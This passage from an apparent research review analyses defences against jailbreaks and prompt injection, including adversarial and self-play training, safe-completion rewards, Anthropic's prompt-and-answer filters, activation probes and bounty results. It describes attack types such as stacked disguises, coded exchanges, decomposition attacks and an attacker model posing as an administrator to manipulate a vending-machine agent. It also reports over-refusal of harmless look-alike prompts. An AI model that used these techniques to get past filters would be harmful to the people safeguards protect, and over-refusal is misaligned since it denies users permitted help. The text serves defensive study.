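Developers need to train on both plain requests and stacked attacks, because training on plain requests did little against stacked attacks, and training on stacked attacks left one plain request in five unblocked. The model trained without harmless prompts had the lowest attack success rate in the table, but it refused more than half of the look-alikes. It also did much worse on the DAN jailbreaks than the model trained on all four kinds of prompt, possibly because a model that has seen the same tactics in harmless prompts can't rely on the tactics alone and has to learn to recognise the request underneath. The full mixture was also a larger dataset, which may explain some of the difference.

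The fall from 71.0% to 1.7% exaggerates what a commercial developer would gain. The researchers had removed all refusals from the general data, so the model that scored 71.0% had almost no safety training. With the refusals left in, the rate was 60.4%.

The test attacks also came from the same process as the training attacks. About 5,700 clusters allow about 16 million pairs, so most test prompts probably used a combination that was absent from the training data. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to resist new combinations of familiar tactics, but weaker evidence about new tactics. The DAN templates, which came from a different source, succeeded about eight times as often as the stacked attacks against the same model. None of these tests was adaptive.

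The amount of data mattered too. Adding just 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made a large difference, but the researchers needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, for the model to handle over 95% of harmful and harmless prompts correctly.

### Training the attacker as well

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as the model improves, because nearly all of them soon fail. Developers can avoid this by training the attacker too. The main difficulty, according to *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), is that automated attackers have tended to produce either varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. If an attacker keeps repeating its most effective attack, the defender learns to resist only that attack.

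By December 2025 OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). GPT-Red, which the company announced in July 2026, applies the idea on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how they trained it by self-play, in which attacker and defender models train against each other. For prompt injections, a round goes roughly as follows:

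1. The system picks a task for the defender, such as answering a question from a user's e-mail, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address.
2. The attacker may alter only material that a real outsider could control, for example the text of one e-mail or part of one web page.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits a final version.
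4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn no reward.
5. The defender encounters the final attack partway through its task. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Requiring the defender to complete its task serves the same purpose as the harmless look-alikes in WildJailbreak. A defender that stopped work whenever it read something suspicious would resist every attack but still do badly in training.

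Self-play alone does not keep attacks varied. When Wallace and colleagues used a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They got more variety by using many defenders with different weaknesses, which forced the attacker to probe each one. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker came to use a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in their self-play version no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

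OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. It then included GPT-Red's prompt injections in GPT-5.6's training.

### What the GPT-Red results measure

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios in a replica of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also reports results for direct injections, which come from the user rather than a third party. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections.

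The 84% measures the attacker's strength against GPT-5.1, an older model that OpenAI had not trained against GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red's lead over the human red-teamers comes partly from the setup, which let it try drafts on the target and revise them. With a single attempt and no access to the target, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers, and much better once it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

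GPT-Red also worked outside its training environments. In one trial, its target was an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a trained attacker also improved on goals absent from its training. A learned attacker can therefore be useful for testing new products, whether or not its attacks help make models more robust.

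The sixfold improvement doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 still fails. A fall from 60% to 10% and a fall from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold, but only the second would reassure an operator much.

The 0.05% is the least informative of the three figures about new attacks, because the attacks come from the attacker that OpenAI used in training. Wallace and colleagues ran several harder tests:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks withstood |
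|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 99.95% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% |
| New GPT-Red attacks on the competition scenarios | over 96% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 100%, after correcting one grading error |
| Prompt injections kept out of training | from just over 50% to 89% |

OpenAI trained on only the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red attacks and held out the stronger half, which makes the test deliberately hard. The held-out injections also included some whole datasets and all software tasks in which the model uses many tools. Grading errors keep any model from reaching 100%. The figures in that row are also for prompt injections, so some of the gap from 99.95% comes from the kind of attack. Even so, they are a better guide than the 0.05% to what might happen when an attacker tries something new. The perfect score against human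 attacks is less impressive than it looks, because those attacks were fixed and already public.

It is unclear whether GPT-Red caused the improvement, because Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with its predecessors, which differ from it in many ways, and not with an otherwise identical model trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The baseline is also unclear because OpenAI had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. A smaller experiment gives more convincing evidence. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and one that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the most robust defender on direct injections kept out of training.

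OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. Outsiders can't rerun them with the same attacker, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to stop its abilities from reaching real attackers. FAR.AI, which is independent, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in its campaign of stacked attacks. But we can't tell from that result how much GPT-Red contributed to the model's robustness. FAR.AI was also testing harmful requests, which are a different problem from the injections OpenAI measured.

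A model can resist a prompt injection by ignoring any instruction that arrives in an e-mail or on a web page, without deciding whether the instruction would be dangerous coming from the user. Many of the direct-injection tasks, such as never revealing a PIN, are similarly clear-cut, and a program can check the result. But a harmful request comes from the user, whom the model is supposed to help, so the model has to judge the content. A model could become very good at ignoring untrusted instructions without getting better at judging whether a user's request is harmful.

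GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, but less than on injections, and Wallace and colleagues list jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks among the areas they still want to expand. In the jailbreak training, a score measured how close the defender's answer came to a maximally harmful one. The attacker earned nothing for prompts that did not resemble a plausible conversation. This rule makes sense if the aim is realistic attacks, but it probably excluded many ciphers and fragmented prompts, so the jailbreak training may have given the defender little practice with either.

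### Self-play on harmful requests

Liu and colleagues applied self-play directly to harmful requests, on five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The same model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to disguise it, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious, and the defender answers the rewritten prompt. A judge model then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender loses points for giving a harmful answer or refusing a harmless prompt, so the attacker can also win by provoking an unnecessary refusal.

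The method is motivated by a simplified version of the game, in which a reward *r* is positive for a good, safe answer, negative for a harmful one and zero for a plain refusal. The defender tries to maximise *r* and the attacker to minimise it. Suppose the two reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender's expected reward must be at least zero, because it could always refuse. If some prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the defender's reward below zero, which contradicts the equilibrium. So every prompt must lead to *r* ≥ 0, meaning a safe response.

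This guarantee is for an ideal end point, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge real training is unlikely to reach exactly. "Safe" also means only whatever the reward model scores as safe. Finally, the argument treats each prompt and its answer as a complete game, so every round would still satisfy the theorem if an attacker combined several safe answers into something harmful.

The experiments are more informative about practice. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks, and added the same kind of ordinary chat data in both cases:

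| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak stacked attacks that succeed | Harmless look-alikes refused | DAN jailbreaks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.2% | 0.8% | 21.7% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 1.2% | 10.4% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 3.1% | 10.6% |

Self-play did clearly better on the stacked attacks and made no difference on DAN, but it led to a few more refusals of harmless prompts. The 37.2% is far above the 1.7% in *WildTeaming at Scale*, but the researchers there trained on stacked attacks from the same process as the test. Liu and colleagues started only from WildJailbreak's plain prompts and had the attacker generate the disguises. The two studies also used different models and judges.

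Liu and colleagues then tried three published attack methods that had no part in the training. AutoDAN searches automatically for effective wording. PAIR rewrites a prompt after each refusal, and X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation. The table gives the attack success rates before and after self-play training:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51.8% → 45.2% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |
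| PAIR | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
| X-Teaming | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

All nine rates fell, so the training made the models resistant to more than their own attacks. The tests also used different judge models from the one used in training, so the models are unlikely to have merely learned to satisfy one judge. But multi-turn attacks still succeeded 62–80% of the time, and on the two larger models their success rate fell less than the other attacks' rates did. Self-play used single prompts, so it did not train the defender to detect conversations that become harmful only gradually.

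These models are small, and a larger one might generalise better, but the pattern is the same as with WildJailbreak and GPT-Red. The gains are largest on attacks like those in training, smaller on unfamiliar ones, and sometimes slight on attacks with a different structure. Adaptive re-tests have broken many published defences, including 12 in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), some of which relied on adversarial training. A developer who wants to know how far training generalises should therefore hold one whole type of attack out of training for testing, and then let an attacker adapt to the finished model.

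### Scoring the answer instead of the apparent intent

Refusal training usually teaches a model to judge from the prompt whether the user means harm, so an obvious attack is to change the stated purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows this weakness with two questions that ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

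Their alternative, safe-completion training, scores what the answer would enable. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers a safer alternative. During reinforcement learning, one reward model gives the answer a safety score *s* and another a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

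Invented values can illustrate the effect on a dual-use question. A detailed answer that breaks the policy might have *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal is safe but not very useful, so it might have *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6, so training favours it. Intent still matters only when the user openly states a wish to do harm, in which case the policy requires a refusal even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

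OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The two models differ in much besides their safety training, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in that training. In this second comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Answers to malicious prompts stayed about as safe and became much more helpful. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

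GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of them posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the matched pair, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the gain was in helpfulness.

These results don't test safe-completion training against determined attackers, because the main prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The training should still help somewhat against the framing attacks that did best in AI4I's campaign, because a false purpose doesn't change what the answer would enable. An exchange classifier should help for the same reason. The attacker would have to mislead the model about its own answer, which is harder than inventing a respectable purpose but still possible, especially if the answer is in code or its danger depends on specialist knowledge.

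Some researchers prefer a firmer line between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, proposes keeping the model's refusals but making them more explanatory and constructive.

Safe-completion training could help against a decomposition attack when one of the parts is itself sensitive. If the attacker needs an exact laboratory procedure and the model gives only an overview, the weaker model that assembles the pieces still lacks the procedure. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's purpose. But the new policy also allows general answers to some questions that the old one refused, so an attacker may collect more background material.

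The method offers no protection when an attack is split into requests that each look ordinary. The reward models score one prompt and its final answer, so a cover letter for a job applicant with a false identity gets the top safety score, and the helpfulness score trains the model to write it well. To train against such attacks, a developer would have to score a whole series of requests together. The training data would also need harmless series that look the same, or the model would learn to refuse honest applicants.

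## Red-teaming trials of filters that read prompts and answers

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate filter to guard it. Testers then attack the filter and the model together, as a real attacker would have to. Anthropic has published trials of two generations of such filters, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both generations are stateless, so they do not address decomposition attacks, in which every exchange is permissible on its own.

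### Training a filter from written rules

The first generation, from 2025, is called Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what the filter should allow and what it should block. The chemical part, for instance, allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic turns the list into a filter:

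1. A model without refusal training writes questions in every category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques, singly and in combination.
3. An automated red-teamer writes further attacks, including long ones and ones that take several turns.
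4. Anthropic trains two language models as classifiers on all of this, together with a pool of ordinary harmless conversations.

To cover a new danger, a developer can add it to the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks. The allowed categories matter as much as the forbidden ones because, like the harmless look-alikes in WildJailbreak, they help teach the filter not to block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

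One of the two classifiers is an input filter, which reads the prompt. The other is a streaming output filter. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off once that estimate passes a threshold. This lets the user start reading at once instead of waiting for the filter to check the whole answer.

Sharma and colleagues tested a version of the filter that guarded against chemical weapons. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on chemists.

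### What the 2025 trials tested

The main human trial used a different, much stricter prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the faults they find, and 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that an unguarded model's answers usually contained. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, but no reported technique drew out answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model's answers.

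The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for practical use. Its success shows that a filter can stop skilled attackers if the developer accepts a very high rate of false alarms, but it is weak evidence that a filter with a tolerable rate could do the same.

Sharma and colleagues tested the usable version only with automated attacks. Like stacked attacks, these combined techniques, and 5,681 of them used techniques and transformations absent from the data augmentation. The model's refusal training alone blocked 14% of the attacks, and adding the filters raised this to over 95%. That is good evidence of generalisation, but the attacks were static, so the result does not measure how long an attacker would need to find a new one that works. The same limit applies to a block rate for one known technique, such as the "over 99%" that *Anthropic's Fable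 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier.

The filters did less well in a public challenge in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the guarded model in about a week. Four teams shared $55,000 in rewards, and one of them passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak.

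The bounty trial also exposed two problems with the grader, which is separate from the filter. The best-scoring reports mostly exploited it by rewording a question until it looked harmless or by drawing out very long answers that earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. That is plausible for the long answers, but a reworded question that still yields the right facts may be a real leak.

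The other problem was a software fault that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to this fault. Filters also give no protection when traffic bypasses them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

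### Reading the answer together with its prompt

When one filter reads only the prompt and another reads only the answer, fragmented prompts and disguised answers can get past both. For example, testers had the model call chemical reagents "food flavourings", which an output filter cannot decode without the prompt.

Anthropic had anticipated some of this and trained the first input filter to block prompts meant to set up a coded exchange. But the filter had to detect the code from the prompt alone, and later testers found codes that it missed.

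The 2026 redesign, Constitutional Classifiers++, therefore replaces the pair with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the growing answer alongside the prompt, in batches of tokens. Cunningham and colleagues found that their ordinary input filter also worked well as an exchange classifier, so they used it unchanged.

But the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of filters. It uses a larger model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to read answers as well as prompts, while the old output filter was a small model.

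### Screening everything cheaply first

To cut the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage cascade. A cheap exchange classifier reads all traffic, and a better one reads only what the cheap one flags. The cheap model costs about a third as much as the better one, which receives about 10% of the traffic. Compared with running the better model on everything, the cost is

1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 43%

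and the first stage accounts for about 77% of that. Cunningham and colleagues also moved to newer models and made the software more efficient. Altogether, the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, and the newer second-stage model alone gave a threefold saving.

A false alarm at the first stage only triggers another check, so the developer can set that stage's threshold low and let it flag a lot of harmless traffic. A miss at the first stage is more serious, because the better model never receives the exchange. A cascade therefore differs from the usual defence in depth, in which any layer can block an attack.

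An invented example shows how much the difference matters. Two filters each miss 10% of attacks. The share of attacks that gets through depends on how the developer combines the filters and on whether they have the same blind spots:

| | Misses are independent | Both miss the same attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Either filter can block | 1% | 10% |
| Both filters must flag before the system blocks | 19% | 10% |

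The top row shows the usual layered arrangement, in which an attack must get past both filters. If the filters' misses partly overlap, the figure falls between 1% and 10%, such as 3.7% when the correlation between the misses is 0.3.

If both filters must flag an attack to block it, the attack needs to get past only one. When each filter catches 90% of attacks and their misses are independent, both catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so 19% get through. The cascade is a version of this arrangement, which is why Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming. A first stage that missed 1% of attacks would add at most one percentage point to the second stage's miss rate, provided the 1% held for new attacks as well as old ones.

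Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence on how often real filters catch the same attacks when either can block. They replayed a sample of the prompts from their 2025 trial against several versions of the system. About 14% succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, 2% after they added the input filter, and 0.5% with both filters. The output filter thus stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had passed the input filter. An attacker who learns which attacks pass both filters will send more of those, so 0.5% is not a reliable estimate of how often later attacks will succeed.

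### Probes on the model's own activations

The cascade still ran a separate language model on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues replaced its first stage with a linear probe, which uses activations that the guarded model has already computed. For each token *t*, the probe calculates

*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀ*ψ*ₜ + *b*)

Here *ψ*ₜ is a list of activations from all the model's layers at that token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight in *W*, sums the results and adds a constant *b*. This gives a raw score, *z*ₜ, which can be any number. The function σ converts that score into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

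Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A simple probe trained on whole exchanges has two weaknesses as a streaming filter. One is that a single odd token can produce a very high score and stop a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore average the raw scores over a sliding window of *M* tokens. With the window they chose, *M* = 16, the smoothed score is

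*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the other 15 tokens in the window each score −2. The high score alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm. The average is (8 − 30)/16 ≈ −1.4, which gives about 20%. Harmful text should produce high scores over many tokens in a row, so it should still raise the average. The deployed system uses an exponential moving average, which gives older scores less and less weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

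The other weakness comes from the labels. Each training exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges might have the same innocent opening, with only one later turning harmful. If the training counted every token equally, the opening would have the label "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other. The probe would then do best by predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout the opening, which would be far too high for innocent text.

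Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving each position its own weight in the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ × error(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The error is the standard binary cross-entropy, which grows when a confident prediction is wrong. The sum in the denominator runs over all positions, so the weights add up to 1. The parameter τ, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on high scores.

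If a harmful exchange has smoothed scores of −3, −3, −3 and then 2, the last position gets 98% of the weight, so the probe is barely penalised for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the highest score and penalises the probe heavily for it. This fits how the filter works in practice, since one confident flag is enough to block everything that follows.

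On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red-teaming, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the first-stage classifier, which uses little compute, and nearly as well as the classifier that uses more, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attacks were fixed in advance, and none of the attackers had been trying to fool a probe.

The probe's scores matched an external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' scores matched each other. Averaging the probe's scores with an external classifier's also worked better than averaging the scores of two external classifiers. Both results suggest that the probe misses different attacks than external classifiers do. The researchers tuned the mix on the same attacks they used for the test, but an equal mix, which needs no tuning, did almost as well.

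In its announcement of the system, Anthropic also argues for probes because tricking the model into a bad answer is, it says, easier than controlling the model's internal activations. This is reasonable, but the trials did not test it separately.

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them. A classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads those, and the system combines the two raw scores:

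*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

When the probe escalates an exchange, the filter averages the probe's and classifier's scores and blocks the exchange if the result passes a threshold. Neither score automatically decides the outcome, but a very confident score from the classifier can outweigh an uncertain one from the probe.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google researchers found a similar benefit from combining a probe with a language model. They trust the probe when its score is very high or very low and consult the language model otherwise. Consulting it in about 8% of cases gave fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. Anthropic's system instead sends everything above a threshold to the second stage, but both systems use the expensive model for only a small share of traffic.

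### Comparing the trials

Anthropic ran a bounty trial on each system as it developed the redesign, with a reimplementation of the 2025 design as the baseline. Participants had to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. This definition is looser than that of a universal jailbreak, which must work on all eight.

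The table's counts, costs and refusal rates come from their paper. The intervals are exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from those counts, and they show how much the rate could vary by chance alone.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries (95% interval) | Production traffic refused | Filter cost (old = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 0.073% | 100 |
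| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's announcement says the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. The rates do fall by that much, but their intervals overlap almost completely. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old filters, it would still get a split of the 15 vulnerabilities at least this favourable about one time in four. For the final system against the old filters, the corresponding probability is about one in seven.

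Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. A result this favourable would occur by chance only about 4% or 5% of the time, so the redesign probably improved robustness. But the trials do not show how the three systems rank against each other. Part of the case for the exchange classifier is its design, which gives it information that the old filters lacked.

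Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The Poisson calculation treats vulnerabilities as independent events, but one inventive participant may find several. Queries are also an uneven measure of effort, because some people send a few careful prompts and others send thousands.

The guarded model also differed between trials. The old filters guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and cascade guarded Opus 4, and the final system guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little because the system's robustness depends mostly on the filter.

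For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading lists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made attacks on the newer systems easier to find. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that were high-risk but not universal, so the net effect is unclear.

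The time attackers needed also suggests that the newer filters are harder to break. Against the old filters, four attacks got answers to all eight questions with half the detail the unguarded model gives, after an average of 27 hours by the participants' own estimates. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The single high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the fastest discovery against any of the other systems, but one attack is too few to estimate a typical time.

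No participant found a universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,736 hours of work. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result is still compatible with a true rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, which is a week and a half of work for ten people.

No bounty participant found an attack that got past the cascade and drew answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. In a footnote, however, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The paper does not identify these experts or give their number of attempts, so their finds are not in the table. Because of these finds, the bounty's result of five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries cannot be read as an upper limit on what an attacker can do.

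The access red-teamers have also affects a trial's results. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic describes giving red-teamers from the American and British governments direct access to classifier scores. An attacker who can see the scores can tell whether a change has helped even when the filter still blocks the prompt.

Automated attackers may soon make hours of human effort a poor measure of robustness. In November 2026 Anthropic announced Anvil, a red-teaming system built on Claude. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that Anvil found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 combinations in the biology tests and matched them in the other. By contrast, in one human bounty on a biology classifier, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious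 jailbreak for only one of eight questions. These are the developer's own results, reported second-hand, but they agree with the footnote that people with good tools find faults that a bounty misses.

### Refusals, costs and the value of a flag

The redesign's clearest gain is its lower cost. The final system costs 3.5% as much as the old filters, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the cost of running Opus 4. This makes it practical to filter all traffic instead of a sample.

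Refusals fell by less than the 87% in Anthropic's announcement, which compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design and ran it on production traffic, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade, so some of the changes that cut costs may also have increased refusals.

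Anthropic measured the 0.05% in a month-long shadow deployment, in which the filter ran on real traffic without blocking anything. This shows how many exchanges the filter would have stopped, but not how many of them were harmful.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a very good filter will flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter flags 0.05% of the total and catches 90% of the harmful ones:

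| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,910 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,994,990 | 9,995,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,000 flags (1.8%) are true cases. The filter in this example is still an excellent detector, because a flag raises the chance that an exchange is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 56. Catching the remaining ten cases would hardly change the 1.8%. For half of the flags to be true cases, the filter would have to flag only 90 harmless exchanges in 10 million, about 55 times fewer than it does.

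The right response to a flag therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Blocking one answer is a minor nuisance to most of the 4,910 people flagged wrongly, and it prevents 90 harmful answers. Banning all 5,000 users would be indefensible. A human reviewer could read all 5,000 exchanges, but more than fifty would be harmless for each harmful one, and after a few hundred harmless exchanges the reviewer may start to miss the harmful ones.

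These figures also average over all users. If most of the 4,910 harmless flags fall on a few thousand biologists and chemists, the filter may constantly obstruct them even though the service's overall refusal rate looks negligible. The probe's higher flag rate on scientific requests supports this concern, so developers should publish refusal rates for such groups alongside the average.

### Does a jailbroken model lose its ability?

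Some attacks disguise a request so heavily that the model answers it badly. Researchers call this drop in performance the jailbreak tax. If the tax were consistently large, a filter that forced attackers to use elaborate disguises would protect people even when it failed to block an attack.

Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks that fragment the request and disguise the answer. They measured its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

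Cunningham and colleagues do not treat this as a safeguard. The two results differ so much that attackers can probably find other disguises that do less damage. Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence for the same conclusion. They studied 28 jailbreaks and found a much smaller average loss in Anthropic's strongest model than in its weakest.

The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Opus 4 is older than Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the later study, and stronger models are better at decoding disguised text. The loss was also greater on GPQA Diamond than on the benchmark that relied most on recalling facts, where the strongest models lost almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a persistent attacker might.

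The result comes from tests of only Anthropic's models, which used harmless multiple-choice questions in place of dangerous requests. A real project involves long procedures, in which small errors can add up. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% of its performance on average. The jailbreak tax may therefore remain large for long tasks even as it disappears for short questions.

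Current filters also block most of the 28 jailbreaks, so their average tax is a poor guide to the attacks that get through. The important exception is an automated attack that searches for weaknesses in the filter. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier 92–100% of the time, depending on the model, and reduced the model's performance by less than 5%. These rates count prompts that the filter failed to block, regardless of whether the answers were useful. But the attack leaves the question unchanged, so the model has nothing difficult to decode. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of the attack that evaded the filter more successfully did no more damage to the model's answers.

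They recommend that developers stop counting the ability a model loses under attack as protection in a safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. A developer could still claim some protection from that loss for a particular model, attack and task, but would have to measure it for that combination, and again when a stronger model comes out.

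## Benchmarks of harmful tasks split into permissible requests

Participants in Anthropic's trials had to get forbidden answers past a filter. In a decomposition attack, the attacker never asks for a forbidden answer, so testers have to measure how much better the attacker does at the whole task with the guarded model's help. Two benchmarks try to measure this, one with multiple-choice questions and the other with agents, which are models that operate software tools for a user. Both needed new tasks because most existing collections of harmful requests are unsuitable.

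### Why ordinary jailbreak test sets don't work

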